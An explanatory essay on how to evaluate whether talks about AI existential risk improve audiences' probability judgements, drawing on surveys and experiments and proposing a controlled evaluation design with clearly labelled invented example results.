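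Outside estimates don't settle whether the rise was an improvement. The break-even point between medians of 50% and 70% is about 59%, so the typical answer improved only if the right figure is higher than that. Most outside medians are far lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid. By that standard, the audience was too worried when it arrived and more so when it left. But the institute asked only about the deaths of more than 10% of people, not about a permanent loss of human power without mass death, and the Harvard question had no deadline. Individual experts also disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates from effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

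### What the newcomers' rise could mean

The newcomers' larger rise fits both explanations. People who are new to a topic have the most to learn, but they also know the fewest objections to a persuasive speaker. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with stories that assumed a problem had occurred. Participants worked with an AI system to write stories in which cuts to science funding had delayed their own medical care. This made the issue feel closer than reading an expert-written story did, by 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding and by 0.16 among the others. Newcomers can therefore respond more strongly even to material that contains no evidence about how likely something is.

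Before the Harvard event, people's familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to their estimates. Afterwards, people less familiar with the arguments tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). This makes it harder to argue that the newcomers were just catching up with people who already knew the arguments, because those people had not started out more worried. The newcomers may have overreacted, or the others may have been too set in their views.

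Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the evidence about them is very thin. Field also found that AI experts changed their answers little after reading one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. Only 87 people completed that part of the survey, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked the familiarity question only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might decide that they had heard only "a little" before it. That would make newcomers seem to have changed their minds more than they did.

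### Why alarm would also raise confidence

People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, with a correlation of 0.29. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, since they came away feeling clearer rather than more uncertain.

Alarm could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone arrives with no clear idea of how AI could kill everyone and leaves with a vivid one. They may feel surer of a higher estimate because disaster is easier to imagine, whether or not that idea is realistic. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in any case. When the national security officials Friedman studied were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

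Learning more can also justify becoming less confident. An attendee who learns that well-informed people's estimates range from almost zero to 99% should probably be less sure of their own estimate.

Probability theory offers another way to check whether people update properly, though it requires more than one event. Before a talk, a coherent person's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 50% who sees an 80% chance that the talk will raise their estimate to 60% must expect it to fall to 10% otherwise, because 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If they expect the talk only to raise their estimate, their estimate should already be higher.

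The speaker had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so his audience could guess which way he would argue. A single rise of six points doesn't show that they failed to allow for this, because they all heard the same talk and it may have been more convincing than they had reason to expect. But if audiences' average estimates reliably rose after alarming speakers and fell after reassuring ones, audiences would be giving too much weight to the most recent speaker.

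### A randomised experiment on headlines

A study can reveal much more if it includes a control group and a second kind of risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three pre-registered experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five news headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They found no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from problems such as bias and misinformation.

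Their results can also help detect general alarm. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The same headlines raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds as much. In the third experiment, the rises were 0.25 and 0.12, and the smaller one was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Concern may therefore have spread to harms the headlines did not cover.

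That spread may be justified, because evidence that AI is powerful could be a good reason to raise both ratings. A hazard unrelated to AI would be a better comparison.

### Designing a better evaluation

If the Harvard organisers planned a new session that covered nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI, they could evaluate it in six steps.

**1. The new design adds control groups.** The organisers randomly assign each registrant to the session, an equally long talk on an unrelated subject, or a plain written summary of the session's evidence. The unrelated talk shows how much answers change when people take the survey twice. The summary shows whether the live session has an effect beyond that of its evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a similar pair of controls, an expert-written story on the same issue and a writing exercise on an unrelated one. The choice of control can change the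 conclusion. In their science funding experiment, personal stories raised support by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, but by a non-significant 0.10 compared with the unrelated writing.

A rough rule gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups:

People per group = 16 × (standard deviation of changes ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

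If people's changes have a standard deviation of one power of ten, detecting a doubling (0.30 on the log scale) takes about 180 people per group. Harvard's 89 people, split into two groups, would have been enough to reliably detect only differences of fourfold or more.

**2. Estimates in two formats** Before and after the session, people type each estimate as a percentage and as "1 in X", in random order and with no lower limit.

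**3. A short coherence battery.** People estimate the total chance of human extinction by 2100 before seeing any causes listed. They then estimate the separate chances for AI, nuclear war, an asteroid, a volcanic eruption and anything else, and the total chance by 2050. The question about unimpeded companies can serve as a test that the speakers never mention.

**4. The study includes one scope pair.** Participants say how much a government should spend on each of two programmes that lower the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. One programme lowers it by 1 in 10,000 and the other by 10 in 10,000. Half of the participants see the smaller reduction first.

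**5. Predicted shifts in estimates for four hazards.** People who disagree about the overall level of AI risk read the script in advance and say which way it should shift the estimates of someone who knew none of the evidence.

| Hazard | What the session provides | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Past false alarms in warning systems | Up, for people who had not known about them |
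| AI | Evidence that the reviewers agree supports a higher estimate | Up, for people who had not known about it |
| Asteroid impact | News that astronomers have ruled out an impact people had feared | Down |
| Volcanic eruption | Nothing | None |

If the reviewers can't agree about AI, the evaluator should still report how the AI estimate changes but leave it out of the score for selective shift.

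**6. The evaluator tests everyone again after three months.** The control groups need to answer again because a war or a major AI incident between the tests could change everyone's estimates. The evaluator should also report how many people in each group did not return.

The evaluator should ask the same questions before and after, or randomise the order of two equivalent sets. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave one group articles warning about the dangers of AI. The 97 people they analysed had less faith in safety testing afterwards. But the first survey asked, for example, whether testing can prevent hacking, while the second asked whether it can prevent unexpected outcomes. Everyone answered the two sets in the same order, so the difference in questions may explain part of the fall. The group's view of AI's effect on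 society also worsened, and that result is more convincing because the question was identical both times.

The survey can also include a few questions that will soon have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Participants could forecast the same event, although a handful of such questions could provide only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

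### Three groups with invented results

The table shows invented results for three groups that attended different versions of the session. Each group began with a median estimate of 1% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the changes are relative to the group that heard an unrelated talk.

| Measure | Better judgement | Uniform rise | Uniform reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI estimate | 3 times higher | 3 times higher | 3 times lower |
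| Nuclear war estimate | 3 times higher | 3 times higher | 3 times lower |
| Asteroid estimate | 10 times lower | 3 times higher | 3 times lower |
| Volcano estimate | No change | 3 times higher | 3 times lower |
| General shift | 0 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Selective shift | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Format gap (2.0 before) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum of causes ÷ total (2.5 before) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Scope slope (0.30 before) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
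| Confidence (2.7 before) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI estimate against outside range of 0.38% to 3% | Depends on the true value | Depends on the true value | Depends on the true value |
| AI estimate after three months | 2 times higher | 2 times higher | 2 times lower |

The Harvard survey measured only the AI estimate and confidence, and neither distinguishes the first group from the second. Confidence rose equally in all three groups. The outside range doesn't distinguish them either, because it contains both break-even points for their AI estimates (1.7% for a rise to 3%, and 0.58% for a fall to 0.33%). The effects had partly lasted at the retest, but that doesn't establish whether people had gained knowledge or fear, since both can last.

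The format gap, the sum of causes and the scope slope identify the group with better judgement, but they could also improve in a group that had only practised arithmetic. Selective shift is the most informative measure here, because practising arithmetic wouldn't give people a reason to worry less about asteroids and more about nuclear war.

An evaluator can also calculate what share of the total risk each person attributes to AI, since that share stays the same if all of the person's estimates change by the same proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert attributes about 30% of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

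### Reporting mixed results

Real results will often fit none of the three columns. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. It taught them that even an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it would do enough harm. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group. The training didn't change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction.

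The trained group's typical estimate of 5% was better than 12% for any true value in the tournament's range of 1% (superforecasters) to 6% (experts), because the break-even point between the two estimates is about 7.7%. A campaigner might still call the result a failure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), for instance, judges messages about AI by their potential to mobilise people, and ranks existential risk as the weakest theme among 1,063 respondents. An accurate report would say that the training brought estimates closer to both outside groups and left priorities unchanged, but that people may only have become more careful with numbers, because everyone answered in percentages.

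The table gives rules for some other combinations.

| Mixed result | What to report | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| More coherent, but further from experts | Fewer contradictions, with no overall claim of better judgement | Which answers changed and why |
| Closer to experts, but no more coherent | Agreement with the benchmark | Whether people copied a figure they had heard |
| Higher in one format, lower in the other | No clear direction of change | People's explanations of their two answers |
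| Steeper scope slope, same probability estimates | A change in how people value larger reductions in risk | Whether they respond to the risk or to bigger numbers |
| Positive selective shift, but every estimate rose | The size of both shifts | Whether people's estimates were too low at the start |

The first combination needs the most care. Suppose a participant puts the total chance of extinction at 3%, but their estimates for separate causes add up to 12%. After the session, they raise the total to 12%. This removes the contradiction, but the break-even point is 6%, so the new total is worse than the old one for any true value from 1% up to 6%.

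The greater distance from the benchmark matters more when the benchmark is better. For asteroids, the evaluator should report that the person has become more consistent and less accurate. For AI, the evaluator should report that accuracy is unknown and read the person's reasons. Someone who raised the total because they remembered a danger they had overlooked has a better reason than someone who only wanted the numbers to add up.

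Running many tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If a session has no effect, an evaluation with twelve independent tests has a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. The evaluator should therefore name one main test in advance, correct the others for multiple comparisons, and publish all the results. Hoes and Gilardi pre-registered 69 hypotheses, and several effects that were significant before correction were no longer significant after it.

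Results that show no significant change also need a margin of error. Suppose the volcano estimate rises by 20%, with a margin of error running from a halving to a tripling. If an evaluator reports only "no significant change", readers might conclude that concern hadn't spread, even though the data are consistent with a uniform threefold rise.
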